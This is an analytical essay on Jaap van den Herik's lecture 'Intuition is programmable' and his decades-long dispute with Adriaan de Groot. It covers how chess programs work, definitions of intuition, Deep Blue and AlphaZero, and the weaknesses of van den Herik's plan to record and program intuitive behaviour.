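# Jaap van den Herik's claim that intuition can be programmed

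## The lecture and the dispute with Adriaan de Groot

On 29 January 2016, the Dutch computer scientist Jaap van den Herik gave his farewell lecture at Tilburg University, *Intuition is programmable*. He claimed that researchers can record people acting on intuition, extract elements from the recordings and build these into future AI programs as blocks of code. The lecture was also a late reply to Adriaan de Groot, the psychologist who had supervised his doctoral thesis. De Groot had told him in 1978 that computers would never play top-level chess because it requires intuition, which nobody can program.

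Van den Herik, born in 1947, came to the question as a chess player. He chose to study mathematics in Amsterdam partly because he could fit it around his games, as he told Beuving (2016) in *Het keerpunt van Jaap van den Herik* ("Jaap van den Herik's turning point"). He took a year off to play full time, won the Dutch student championship in 1968, and scored four and a half points out of ten at the world student championships. He concluded that he was a good player but not a top one. A staff post at Delft led him to chess programs, which then could not even give mate with king and queen against a bare king. His Delft thesis of 1983 was *Computerschaak, schaakwereld en kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Computer chess, the chess world and artificial intelligence"). He then held chairs in computer science at Maastricht from 1987 and Tilburg from 2008. From 1988 he also held a part-time chair in law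 and computing at Leiden, where he argued in his inaugural lecture of 1991 that computers can judge court cases. The *Expanded BioGraphy* kept by the Max Euwe Centrum, a chess centre in Amsterdam, calls him a founding father of AI in the Netherlands.

Besides the Tilburg text, the lecture exists as a shortened and slightly adapted article, *Computers and Intuition*, in the ICGA Journal, the computer games quarterly that van den Herik had edited since 1983. The article's abstract is more careful than the lecture's title. In it he calls his conclusion "provisional, but undeniable in my opinion" and limits it to mental intuition, the kind by which someone solving a problem reaches a judgment without being able to say how. Both versions distinguish mental intuition from physical, emotional and environmental intuition, but only the abstract limits the claim to it. Both end by saying, without this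 limit, that intuition can be programmed. In the article, van den Herik also expects progress from work on the board game Go by "GoogleMind", evidently Google DeepMind. At the same point in the Tilburg text, he expects it only from the successors of one of his own doctoral students.

### How a chess program picks a move

The programs that van den Herik and De Groot argued about relied on search and an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead. It might count one point for a pawn, three for a knight, five for a rook and nine for a queen, then add or subtract fractions of a point for features such as an exposed king. The result is a single number, positive when White stands better and negative when Black does. In most programs of the time, a person had chosen the features and their weights.

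Search is the program's examination of possible moves and replies before it chooses. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The positions after A score +3 and −2, and those after B score +1 and 0. Black will choose the reply with the lower score, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B. This rule is called minimax. At any depth, the program scores the positions at the far end and carries the numbers back, taking the highest where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. The number of lines to examine grows quickly, however. With some 35 legal moves in an ordinary position, three moves by each side already make about 1.8 billion lines of play.

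A program can skip part of that work. If it has already found B to be worth 0, it can drop A once it finds the reply that scores −2, since Black's other replies cannot make A any better for White. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that this shortcut, called alpha–beta, always gives the same value as full minimax, as van den Herik (2018) recounts in *Computer chess*, his history of the field. Programmers could also have a program consider only plausible moves. In a 1950 paper, Claude Shannon called the exhaustive approach Type A and the selective one Type B. Type A, nicknamed brute force, did better than many people had hoped. In a match by telegraph in 1966 and 1967, a brute-force program from Moscow beat a more selective one from Stanford 3–1.

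A grandmaster, by contrast, seems to think of a good move before he has tried the alternatives, and often he cannot say where it came from.

### De Groot's argument

De Groot (1914–2006) was a chess journalist before he became a professor. He began his study of chess thinking at the AVRO tournament of 1938, according to KWABC's *Adrianus Dingeman de Groot*, and the work grew into his 1946 Amsterdam thesis, *Het denken van den schaker* ("The thinking of the chess player"). His subjects included six grandmasters, among them the world champion Alexander Alekhine and the former champion Max Euwe, as well as Dutch masters, strong Amsterdam players and some weaker ones. For the English edition, *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot wrote a new last chapter relating his earlier findings to the machine simulation of thinking.

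Chess programmers knew this work well. Van den Herik traces some of Shannon's and Alan Turing's ideas to De Groot's thesis, and says the 1958 program by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon was based on it. De Groot, the sceptic in this dispute, was guest of honour at the 1986 world computer chess championship in Cologne, according to ChessBase's *Adriaan de Groot, chess psychologist (1914–2006)*.

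At their first meeting about the thesis, in 1978, van den Herik told him that he was thinking of putting De Groot's theories into a program, and that in time the research would lead to a program stronger than the human world champion. De Groot was happy to supervise him but thought the prediction flawed. Van den Herik gives his reasoning in four steps:

1. Intuition is a vital part of chess.
2. Grandmasters play so well because they have it.
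3. Nobody can program intuition.
4. Therefore computers will never play at grandmaster level.

The first two steps are about people. They support the conclusion only if "vital" means that no player of any kind could reach grandmaster level without intuition, and experiments on human players cannot show that. A machine might reach that level without it. If one did, step 4 would fail, and so would step 1, at least in the strong sense, but step 3 would be unaffected.

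De Groot gave a separate argument for step 3. According to van den Herik's summary of the English edition, De Groot held that intuition is not irrational and is usually right, but that a player cannot explain his intuition, so nobody can turn it into a program. This follows for programs whose rules a person has stated. To extend the conclusion to every possible program, De Groot also needed the premise that a program can contain only what somebody has first put into words.

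In 1978 Van den Herik said he believed that new technologies would solve the problem, though he did not know how. This showed confidence more than it made an argument, and it did not attack either gap. If his later account is right, he had a better reply by the time of his thesis defence, which was that intuition rests on knowledge stored in the unconscious and that one of the tasks of AI is to make that knowledge explicit. This reply disputes step 3 without disputing the importance of intuition in chess.

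Much of this story depends on van den Herik's later retellings, which are the main source for De Groot's spoken argument and differ from one another. In the 2016 text, the conclusion of De Groot's 1978 argument is about "grandmaster level", and at the defence De Groot says that a strong chess program is impossible without intuition. In *De kracht van de blinde vlek* (2021) ("The power of the blind spot"), van den Herik's farewell lecture at Leiden, De Groot says at the same defence that computers will never beat the human world champion. The 2018 history also includes the claim about the world champion, but presents it as the conclusion of De Groot's 1986 article "Intuition in Chess".

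Older evidence does not settle which wording is right. In his 1991 essay *Rubrum*, van den Herik calls De Groot a "disbeliever" and describes himself as expecting grandmaster-level play before long, which fits the 2016 wording. De Groot's own 1983 article in the weekly Intermediair supports the other wording, since the fuller form of its title includes the words "Computers as world champion". Perhaps De Groot said both things on different occasions, or set a higher standard as the machines improved. Which wording is right affects how long his forecast held. The program Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988, nine years before IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

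### What the chess world expected

De Groot's view was common among grandmasters. Around 1980 van den Herik interviewed ten of them about the future of computer chess, and he and De Groot analysed the answers together. Only Genna Sosonko, in August 1980, said he was convinced that the computer would beat humans, and he rated its chances very high in every respect. Van den Herik reports that many of the others could imagine a computer reaching 2500 to 2550 Elo points, but no more. (Elo is the rating system of chess; a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four.) He and De Groot never found out why the limit should be there, and the grandmasters often said that they knew nothing about computers.

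That ceiling of 2500 is roughly where the grandmaster title begins, so these sceptics ruled out only play at the very top. They accepted that a machine could reach ordinary grandmaster strength, which is more than step 4 allows in its 2016 wording.

Robert Hübner, one of the ten, complained instead that everyone had so far relied on brute force. He told van den Herik in October 1980 that chess is a play of forces between the pieces, and that these forces obey laws as they do in physics. Researchers should find the laws and translate them into computer language, he said. Hübner had little faith in the machines of his day, but his advice assumes that someone could write down what matters in a chess position. On De Groot's view, the most important part of it cannot be written down.

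Max Euwe, world champion from 1935 to 1937, held a view closer to De Groot's. In the 1960s he had led a research project that tried to make a computer play a reasonable game, but it ended with two dissenting opinions and without a program. In his inaugural lecture at Tilburg in 1964, he called inspiration the essential element of high-level chess. He said that some masters know and see everything but never reach the top because they lack the occasional lucid thought. On 10 June 1980 van den Herik asked him whether a player without such thoughts could become strong after all. Euwe replied that, by his old statement, "the answer is no and I still stick to that answer." Van den Herik took this to mean that computers would never play strongly, since a computer never gets a hunch. That is a natural reading, but van den Herik drew the conclusion about computers himself, as he had asked Euwe about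 players.

The grandmaster Jan Hein Donner was ruder. In an open letter in the newspaper NRC Handelsblad, van den Herik challenged him to play Belle, the reigning world computer chess champion, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon. Donner dismissed such machines as expensive junk in his reply, which van den Herik (2018) reprints in *Computerschaak*, and complained that even a casual game against one advertised the nonsense. He agreed to play anyway because he was a professional. He won in 56 moves in Delft on 5 March 1982 and compared Belle's play to that of his four-year-old niece. Van den Herik saw the game as a step towards a match with the world champion.

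In his thesis, Van den Herik predicted that a program would play better chess than the human world champion before 2000. Donner did not believe it, and neither did other well-known Dutch players such as Hans Ree and Hans Böhm. Van den Herik told Beuving in 2016 that people had called him mad.

### The thesis defence and the Leiden vote

Van den Herik defended the thesis on 21 June 1983. Five professors had questioned him when the beadle, the university officer who ends a Dutch thesis defence, came in after 45 minutes to close the session. The rector added ten minutes so that De Groot, who had travelled from the island of Schiermonnikoog, could oppose his own doctoral student. Van den Herik remembers the audience holding its breath. He said in 2021 that he and De Groot had already been through the same arguments at meetings in Leiden, Amsterdam and Groningen, and that the rector ended the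 exchange by declaring it a draw.

De Groot was not satisfied with a draw and wrote the Intermediair article, on chess intuition and "the blind spot of Van den Herik". The accounts again differ on small points. According to the 2016 text, van den Herik received a draft six days after the defence, with an invitation to write a short epilogue. According to the 2021 lecture, the magazine asked him for a comment two weeks after the defence. He replied in print, still disagreeing, and came to admire De Groot as a fighter. Nearly forty years later he named his last lecture after the blind spot.

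They met again in public in 1987, when Marcel Fresco organised a debate on artificial intelligence in Leiden. Each man had ten minutes. Van den Herik showed slides of the latest results of ChipTest, the predecessor of Deep Thought and then Deep Blue. De Groot played those results down and stressed the role of intuition. The audience voted, and Fresco announced a 50–50 result. After an hour of discussion and a short break, the audience voted again, and Fresco announced the same result.

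The figures deserve little weight because the voting was messy. Van den Herik could see people in the front row who had changed to his side, so others must have left it. He suspected afterwards that Fresco had been kind to him and that De Groot had narrowly won. If so, van den Herik did not win a majority even after an hour of argument before an audience that had just seen the strongest machines of the day.

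The two men stayed friends. In 2006, the year De Groot died, van den Herik and his wife visited him on Schiermonnikoog. De Groot told them that he and van den Herik had seldom agreed and had had a lovely time.

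## What "intuition" means, and whether chess programs have it

De Groot and van den Herik argued for so long partly because they meant different things by intuition. The lecture gives three definitions, and whether a chess program has intuition depends on which one is used.

### Three definitions

In the 1967 *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, as van den Herik quotes it, the philosopher Richard Rorty defines intuition in its most common sense as a hunch, an "unjustified false belief not preceded by inference". "False" is almost certainly a slip for "true", because otherwise a grandmaster who senses the right move would have no intuition, and van den Herik's own gloss, from his 1983 thesis, is "irrational and yet true". He added there that a chess player shows intuition by pointing to the good move without trying all the others. That description is too loose without the condition that no reasoning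 comes first, because an alpha–beta program also skips moves.

De Groot defined intuition as "having judgements (or making decisions) in a manner that cannot be made explicit". He did not say who is unable to make it explicit, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

The third definition comes from Donald Michie, a British AI researcher who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In an interview on 10 April 1981, he told van den Herik that intuition is "a name for rule-based behaviour where the rules are not accessible for consciousness". Van den Herik thinks that this definition and De Groot's both agree with Rorty's. Michie's agrees with Rorty's only if "inference" means conscious inference, since a player who applies a rule without noticing is still inferring something.

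If Michie is right, intuition is programmable in principle, because the rules exist and someone other than the player may be able to find them. In 1979 Ross Quinlan published a method for deriving rules from large collections of examples, in a book that Michie edited, and chess programmers hoped to use it on databases of solved endgames. The method can work from the player's moves, or simply the right moves, without his explanation. But Michie's definition depends on there being rules behind a hunch, which De Groot's side would dispute.

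### From "cannot explain" to "cannot program"

If De Groot meant that the player himself cannot make his judgment explicit, it may still be possible to program it. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), written within days of Deep Blue's victory, the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave an example of a programmed skill that people cannot explain. People have no idea how they recognise spoken words, he pointed out, yet most voice-recognition systems of the time did so with hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. The example does not show whether the machine and the listener recognise words in the same way. McDermott thought it possible that they do, and called introspection "a lousy way to theorize about thinking".

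If De Groot instead meant that nobody could ever make the judgment explicit, then no written program could contain it. That claim is much stronger, and his 1946 thesis gives it little support. There he divided what a master has learned into knowledge, which he can put into words, and "experience in the narrow sense", which he cannot. Later writers call the second kind tacit knowledge, and De Groot held that intuition rests mainly on it. He compared it to the habits of a tennis or billiards champion.

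De Groot also described a gradual passage from explicit knowledge to intuition. A player may know that a certain opening position calls for a certain move. He may know only that a method suits positions with certain features, or he may use the method without being able to say which features prompted it. One of De Groot's subjects could report only that he sometimes felt like playing such a move in such a position. At the far end, a player cannot report even that. But De Groot wrote that tacit knowledge can become explicit at any time, once the player becomes clearly aware of it. He expected intuition to become less of a puzzle as psychologists learned how this experience develops. His account puts no permanent barrier between intuition and explicit rules.

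The thesis also complicates De Groot's explanation of why grandmasters play so well. Euwe, who took part under the label G5, consciously organised his thinking to an unusual degree and relied less on intuition than other players did, yet he had been world champion. He surely relied on tacit knowledge too, but the very best players evidently differ in how much they use it.

### Hidden rules or recognition

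The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from 1965 onwards, attacked the idea behind Michie's definition. He argued that experts cannot state their rules because they no longer follow any. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how beginners start from rules, leave them behind with practice, and eventually respond to whole situations based on earlier ones. They argued that having learned with rules does not prove that an expert still uses them unconsciously, just as a cyclist who learned with stabilisers does not ride on invisible ones.

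Michie's side can answer that a program needs only a description that fits the expert's behaviour. Equations describe a planet's path, and an astronomer can program them even though the planet does not solve them. This answer keeps intuition programmable but weakens the definition, because the rules would then be part of the observer's description and need not be in the player's head. Dreyfus damaged his own credibility on chess. In 1965 he mocked programs for failing to reach even amateur level, and in 1967 he lost to one, Mac Hack Six, in 37 moves. Seymour Papert, who had invited him to play, said the loss showed only that Dreyfus was not good at chess. Papert's remark was fair, since the game had no bearing on Dreyfus's theory of skill.

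Herbert Simon, who had helped write the 1958 chess program, held that intuition is recognition, which requires neither hidden rules nor a special grasp of the whole. A cue in the position gives the player access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the move. In *Can Deep Blue make us happy?*, the psychologist Gobet (1997) lists evidence that fits this view well. Experts' eyes reach the key parts of a position sooner than novices' eyes do. Strong players remember positions much better than weak players do, and they remember positions from real games better than random positions. Kasparov plays at roughly his normal strength against eight international-level masters at once, although he has far less time for each move. If his strength came mainly from calculating, the loss of time should hurt his play badly.

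Simon's view is close to what De Groot had written in 1946, and it makes intuition seem like an ordinary thing to program if somebody can get the stored experience into the machine. It also explains why people might refuse to call the result intuition. McDermott imagined a grandmaster whose skill is comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, and observers call him insightful, but they would call a computer blind if they watched it go through the same 10,000 positions one by one.

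### What Deep Blue's victory settled

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ on 11 May 1997, examining some 200 million positions a second. De Groot's conclusion was now plainly false, so at least one of his premises had to be false too. In Van den Herik's view, either intuition is not vital to chess, because a program without it beat the world champion, or the program did have intuition, implicit in the chess knowledge that people had built into it.

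The first reading refutes De Groot without helping van den Herik, because it does not challenge step 3 of De Groot's argument. Van den Herik already had this reading in October 1997, when he told Maastricht University's *Continuum* that one might "program around" intuition. He said that Leonardo da Vinci gave his flying machine flapping wings, and that when this failed, people built around the problem with fixed wings and engines. McDermott, by contrast, wrote that saying Deep Blue does not really think about chess is like saying that an aeroplane does not really fly because it does not flap its wings. Van den Herik's comparison suggests that the machine did without the human ability, while McDermott's suggests that it had the ability in another form, so the comparison with aircraft cannot decide between the two readings.

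There is good evidence that search can substitute for judgment. At a bridge evening in 1989, van den Herik and Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, tried to agree how far ahead a computer would have to look to beat the strongest grandmaster every time. They measured this in plies, or single moves by one side. A machine has to look further ahead than a human because a human is better at judging the final position. They agreed that 25 plies would be enough, Karpov said that 16 would not, and he began to hesitate at 18. Van den Herik estimated that Kasparov looked 10 to 12 plies ahead. Deep Blue beat him while examining only 14 plies in full, though winning one match is a much weaker result than winning every time.

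Gobet also questioned how good human judgment is. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, world-class grandmasters make so many errors that against perfect defence they would need on average four times as many moves as necessary. Under the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, they would often fail to win. Textbook authors, who can move the pieces and take their time, still need about twice as many moves as necessary. Gobet concluded that intuition only partly makes up for people's limited ability to calculate.

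Van den Herik needs the second reading, which has some support. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue*, Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997) disagreed about where the machine's strength came from. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed it to brute calculation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov a year earlier and had since become only twice as fast. They estimated that, after pruning, it had four or five moves to consider at each ply. With four, searching one ply deeper takes four times as much work, so doubling the speed adds only half a ply. They therefore attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge. The program had a large store of openings and a better evaluation function, which could value a bishop differently depending on the arrangement of the pawns. Grandmasters had helped IBM with this (*What Deep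 Blue Learned From Grandmasters*, 1997).

But by De Groot's distinction of 1946, whatever the grandmasters told the programmers was knowledge and no longer intuition. McDermott noted that chess masters could read a log of Deep Blue's calculations perfectly well, and he thought this was why IBM withheld the logs from Kasparov during the match. Although Simon and Munakata stressed Deep Blue's use of patterns, they judged it still "far behind humans in pattern recognition and its application to intuition and creativity".

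Some of Deep Blue's moves looked like intuition. In the second game it declined to win a pawn and played a quiet bishop move, 37.Be4, which decided the game. Kasparov could not believe that a machine had found it and suspected human help. In the fifth game it began an attack that no commentator understood and drew from a position that had seemed hopeless. Yet a deep enough search can produce a surprising move without any tacit knowledge, so surprise is weak evidence of intuition. When pressed in 1997 on whether the computer had intuition, even van den Herik would say only that it played chess well. He argued that computers could have intuition because it is only access to unconscious knowledge. His example was an Apple Macintosh, which finds an old article about ABBA faster than its author can remember it, but by that standard any program with a search function has intuition.

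The second reading would need evidence beyond a program's results that the program has intuition. Gobet proposed a test in which researchers could vary Deep Blue's settings, see which combinations lead to play that human experts would call intuitive, and use those findings to build a model of intuition. IBM retired the machine after the match, and van den Herik offers no comparable experiment.

On 27 May 1997, De Groot replied to the defeat in NRC Handelsblad, in an article whose title means "Intuition is indispensable for chess players". Van den Herik found the article resigned, cool and aloof, and thought De Groot should have used the moment to reconsider. De Groot did have to give up the forecast, but if the title refers to human players, he had little reason to reconsider its claim, because a machine's victory does not show that people could play without intuition.

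### Programs that learn

Go was a harder test because programmers met the obstacle De Groot had described. According to van den Herik, the main difficulty was evaluating positions, more than the huge number of possible moves. Nobody could write a good evaluation function. From about 2004, programmers avoided this problem by having programs play many random continuations and check how they ended. DeepMind's AlphaGo then learned to judge positions through training, and the company published the program's first major result in the same week as the Tilburg lecture.

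AlphaGo contains a network that proposes moves using a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The program first turns the board into grids of numbers that show whether each point holds a black stone, a white stone or nothing. Each layer of the network combines the numbers from neighbouring points according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible move.

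At first the weights were random, and so were the proposals. The developers trained the network on some 30 million positions from games by strong players, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the weights slightly to make the human's move more probable. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the algorithm favoured moves that had led to wins. In a real game, AlphaGo's search concentrates on the moves with high probabilities, and a second network, trained to predict the winner, serves as the evaluation function.

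AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in the autumn of 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in May 2017. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat an earlier version 100–0. AlphaZero brought the same method to chess later in 2017. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted its weights towards the moves its search had selected most often, so that it could later pick such moves without searching first. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest hand-written programs, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about a thousandth as many positions a second. According to Leiden University's *Aske Plaat in NRC on AlphaZero's success* (2018), the Leiden computer scientist Aske Plaat attributed the success to pattern recognition that lets the program look further ahead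 than a person can.

These programs disprove the premise De Groot needed to rule out every possible program. Nobody had put, or could have put, AlphaZero's judgment into words before the program had it. Simon and Munakata anticipated this in 1997, when they wrote that human programming could not supply the patterns and that machines would have to learn them on their own.

Whether AlphaZero has intuition is less clear. On Simon's view, its network has something very like it, since features of the position call up a move that worked in similar positions before. On Rorty's definition, the answer depends on whether a probability counts as a belief and whether a series of multiplications counts as inference. De Groot's definition fits learned programs better than it fitted Deep Blue, because anyone with access can print out all the weights, but they don't explain the move in terms a chess player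 could use. In 1946, though, de Groot had called a choice intuitive when the player could not trace it to a known rule, a remembered game, an understanding of why the move works, or plain taste. That test assumes a player who can be asked for reasons and fails to give them, so a network that only outputs numbers passes it too easily.

Michie's definition has the same weakness, but worse. A program follows rules, and if it has no consciousness, none of those rules are accessible to its consciousness. By that standard, both Deep Blue and a pocket calculator have intuition. Van den Herik says Michie's definition was his guideline for computer chess, but it can help him only as an account of human intuition.

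*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), describes a program that plays without search, to which one might attribute AlphaZero's strength. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 270 million weights, on positions from ten million online games. Stockfish had estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in these positions, which gave about 15 billion examples. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without considering the opponent's replies. In blitz games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster strength, though Lichess ratings run higher than official ones.

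This is the best evidence so far for the claim that mental intuition can exist in a program. The transformer does what De Groot's grandmasters seemed to do, judging a position at a glance from past examples, and it cannot produce an explanation of its judgments. Its examples came from Stockfish's search, so it learned from the results of a great deal of calculation, but a grandmaster's experience also includes many hours of calculation, his own and other people's. However, the transformer does not support the lecture's idea of how to program intuition, since nobody extracted the elements of intuition and wrote them as blocks of code.

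In 2018, Van den Herik could have used most of these results, though not the transformer, to choose between his two readings. In his history of computer chess, he repeats both almost word for word without choosing between them. He says that DeepMind's network charted the details of the game in an unprecedented way, gives AlphaZero's score against Stockfish, and leaves the commentary to the reader.

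### Poincaré on mathematicians

Van den Herik also quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote of an intuition of mathematical order that lets some people divine "hidden harmonies and relations". According to Poincaré, most people have neither this intuition nor an unusual memory, so they cannot understand higher mathematics. Others have a little of the intuition, along with an excellent memory and great powers of attention. They can learn the details by heart, understand mathematics and sometimes apply it, but "they cannot create". Only people with more of the intuition can hope to become creators, even if their memory is unremarkable. Van den Herik cites this passage because it matches De Groot's belief that intuition belongs to a happy few.

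In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. Poincaré would have expected a machine to be, at best, like people who have great memories but cannot create mathematics, and he would have been wrong. Either creating mathematics does not require the special intuition, or the machines have some form of it. We cannot tell which from the proofs, because a finished proof does not show how the prover came to try its steps.

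## The proposal to record intuitive behaviour and program it

Van den Herik's own plan for programming intuition comes at the end of the lecture's argument. It takes up only a few sentences and does not mention chess. It has four steps:

1. Record people's behaviour and store the recordings.
2. Mark the intuitive decisions in them.
3. Extract the considerations behind those decisions.
4. Have a programmer write these considerations in a form that fits the rest of a program, as "program blocks".

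Van den Herik presents the first two steps as conditions. If researchers can save the behaviour and register the intuitive decisions, he says, "then it should be possible" to obtain the considerations hidden in the data. A few lines later, he no longer mentions the conditions and is convinced that it can be done.

Van den Herik compares the work to genetic engineering, in which researchers identify the genes that cause serious diseases. Geneticists can tell who has a disease before they look for the gene. Researchers looking for intuition would also need a way to tell which decisions were intuitive, and van den Herik does not offer one. Also, most common diseases depend on many genes with small effects. If intuition is like that, there may be no separate considerations to extract.

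### Paintings and music

The first evidence comes from research on paintings. After Eric Postma finished a thesis on pattern recognition in 1994, van den Herik suggested that they try to recognise who had made a picture instead of what was in it. Their student Igor Berezhnoy pursued this in a 2009 thesis, *Digital Analysis of Paintings*. One of its questions was whether painters leave visual "fingerprints" that identify them whatever the style or subject.

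According to van den Herik, recognition depends on the brush stroke, the composition and the combination of colours. He thinks that a database of these features would contain basically all the characteristics of a painter, and that a program could use it to compose a "new" Van Gogh. He admits that recognising intuitive expressions in art differs from creating them, but expects the stored results of recognition to make creation possible. This is a large step, because the features that distinguish Van Gogh from other painters may be far too few to make a painting from.

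Van den Herik calls the imagined painting "perfect". He says only seasoned experts might spot it, because Van Gogh made small mistakes in his own style and a program does not. This counts against his proposal, because if experts can tell the difference, the database has left something out. Also, these departures from Van Gogh's style are mistakes only if his usual habits are the standard. In some of them, he may have judged that the picture needed something else, which is the kind of judgment the program was supposed to capture.

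A team sponsored by the bank ING tried something very similar with Rembrandt. In April 2016, about ten weeks after the lecture, it presented *The Next Rembrandt*, a portrait based on measurements of 346 paintings. The team chose a bearded man in dark clothes and a hat because such sitters were the most common in Rembrandt's portraits. Software then worked out typical features and proportions for the face, and a 3D printer built up the layers of paint. The result looks like a Rembrandt to most people, but Rembrandt presumably did not choose his subjects by working out what was most common in his existing work.

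Music gave van den Herik a working example. The American composer David Cope had written a program that composed in the style of Bach and Mozart. It cut existing scores into short fragments, looked for patterns that recurred across a composer's works, and recombined the fragments so that they connected much as they had in the originals. (Van den Herik also credits Cope with four composing tools, but at least two of them, Liquid Notes and Maestro Genesis, were other people's work.)

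In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces, one by Bach, one by Cope's program and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The listeners thought the program's piece was by Bach and Larson's piece was by the program.

Cope's program comes closer to the four steps than anything else in the lecture. It extracted elements from records of a composer's choices and used them in new work. However, these elements were patterns in finished music. A score shows which chord Bach chose but not why he preferred it to the alternatives, so a program can copy the choice without having anything like his reason. Fooling an audience shows that the program copied well, but not that it contains Bach's judgment.

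### Recording people

Van den Herik relied on his doctoral student Ruud Mattheij for recordings of behaviour. Mattheij joined a project on "persuasive agents", on-screen characters meant to persuade households to use less energy or water. Such a character must detect how people react to it, and van den Herik hoped it would also recognise their intuitive feelings.

Mattheij started from the Microsoft Kinect, a camera that measures the distance to each point in a 640 by 480 pixel image. An existing method found body parts by comparing the depths of single pixels. Mattheij compared whole regions instead, so that one bad reading should matter less. *Depth-based detection with region comparison features* (Mattheij, Groeneveld and colleagues, 2016), which van den Herik co-authored, presents this method. Mattheij's thesis, *The eyes have it* (2016), was still with its examiners at the time of the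 lecture. Van den Herik gives its main question as how far depth information can help to detect body parts and behaviour. Detecting a raised hand does not show whether the person raised it intuitively.

Mattheij also built STAGE, a database of gestures and facial expressions with depth data and annotations, because researchers had no public collection of this kind. According to van den Herik, there was none for spontaneous gestures, let alone for intuitive behaviour. STAGE therefore supports step 1. Van den Herik does not claim that anyone had marked intuitive decisions in it, so step 2 had not begun.

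The experiments on mimicry come closer to unconscious behaviour. In *Vocal and Facial Imitation of Humans Interacting with Virtual Agents*, Mattheij, Nilsenova and Postma (2013) had people talk to an on-screen agent while varying its vocal pitch and facial expressions. The participants imitated both. Mattheij, Postma-Nilsenová and Postma (2015) reported the same result from a computer analysis of the recordings, and took it as a sign that people unconsciously recognise emotion and form a social connection with the agent.

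In the lecture, van den Herik says that the agents mimicked the people, when in fact the people mimicked the agents. This matters for his argument because an agent that picked up and reproduced people's unconscious behaviour would be a small example of what he proposes. The actual result is evidence only about how people behave.

Mimicry is also hard to identify in any one person. Stevens, Pinchbeck and colleagues (2016), in *Mimicry and expressiveness of an ECA in human-agent interaction*, tested 40 women with an animated head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Each woman read sentences aloud and the head repeated them, getting a word wrong half the time. When she corrected it, she would often nod or raise her eyebrows at the right word. The women made fewer of these gestures when the head copied them, 4.35 on average against 5.85 when it did not, although the researchers had expected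 more. In a final round, the head spoke first and made ten gestures, of which the women copied 1.33 on average. At that rate, a researcher studying a recording could easily mistake a coincidence for mimicry.

The face is a doubtful guide to inner states. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl in only about 30 per cent of cases when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons. Alan Cowen and colleagues reported more favourable evidence in *Nature* in 2021. Using six million videos from 144 countries, they found that 16 facial expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. The two findings are compatible, because a tendency across millions of videos does not let anyone read a particular face with confidence. Both also concern emotion, which people often show, and there is much less reason to expect a chess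 player's face to reveal whether he calculated a move or felt it.

For mental intuition, recordings of people solving problems would be a better place to start. De Groot had made such records for his 1946 thesis by asking chess players to think aloud. But the players could report only what they were aware of, so an intuitive choice appears in the transcript mainly as a move without a stated reason. Real work also mixes intuition with much deliberate reasoning. In the journal version of the lecture, van den Herik quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that using his "intuitive method" successfully took an unusual amount of checking and rechecking. Someone labelling a recording of Feynman at work would have to separate the hunches from the checks, and Feynman might not be able to help.

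### From the right move to the reason for it

Step 3 would be hard even if researchers had a perfect record of good decisions. Van den Herik had already described such a record in 1991. Lewis Stiller had used a supercomputer to solve the chess ending of rook and bishop against two knights. A program builds this kind of database by starting from the positions in which one side has reached its goal, such as mate, and working back to those one move earlier, then two, and so on until it finds no new positions. Stiller's database contained more than six billion positions. In the hardest of them, White needs 223 moves to trade the bishop for a knight and reach a won ending of rook against knight, which takes 19 more moves.

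Anyone with the database can look up the best move in every position. But as van den Herik pointed out, nobody knows why that move is best, except that it reaches the goal fastest. Players want to understand an ending through concepts such as pins, forks and cutting off the king. He asked whether a program could find such concepts and use them properly, and wondered which laws computers would have discovered ten years later. By 2016 he expected researchers to extract considerations from recordings of people, which would be far smaller than the database and full of errors. Step 3 makes sense if Michie was right that there are rules behind a hunch. Even then, researchers may not be able to recover the rules from the decisions alone.

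Researchers have since had some success by studying a program's internal workings as well as its moves. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), searched for chess concepts that AlphaZero had learned and people had not. AlphaZero's network turns each position into a list of numbers. They looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero's search preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was largely absent from human games and an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples.

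Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and tried fresh positions of the same kinds. All four did better on the fresh positions. The sample was small, and practice may explain some of the gain. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to step 3, and it shows that researchers can isolate and pass on parts of some judgments that nobody wrote down.

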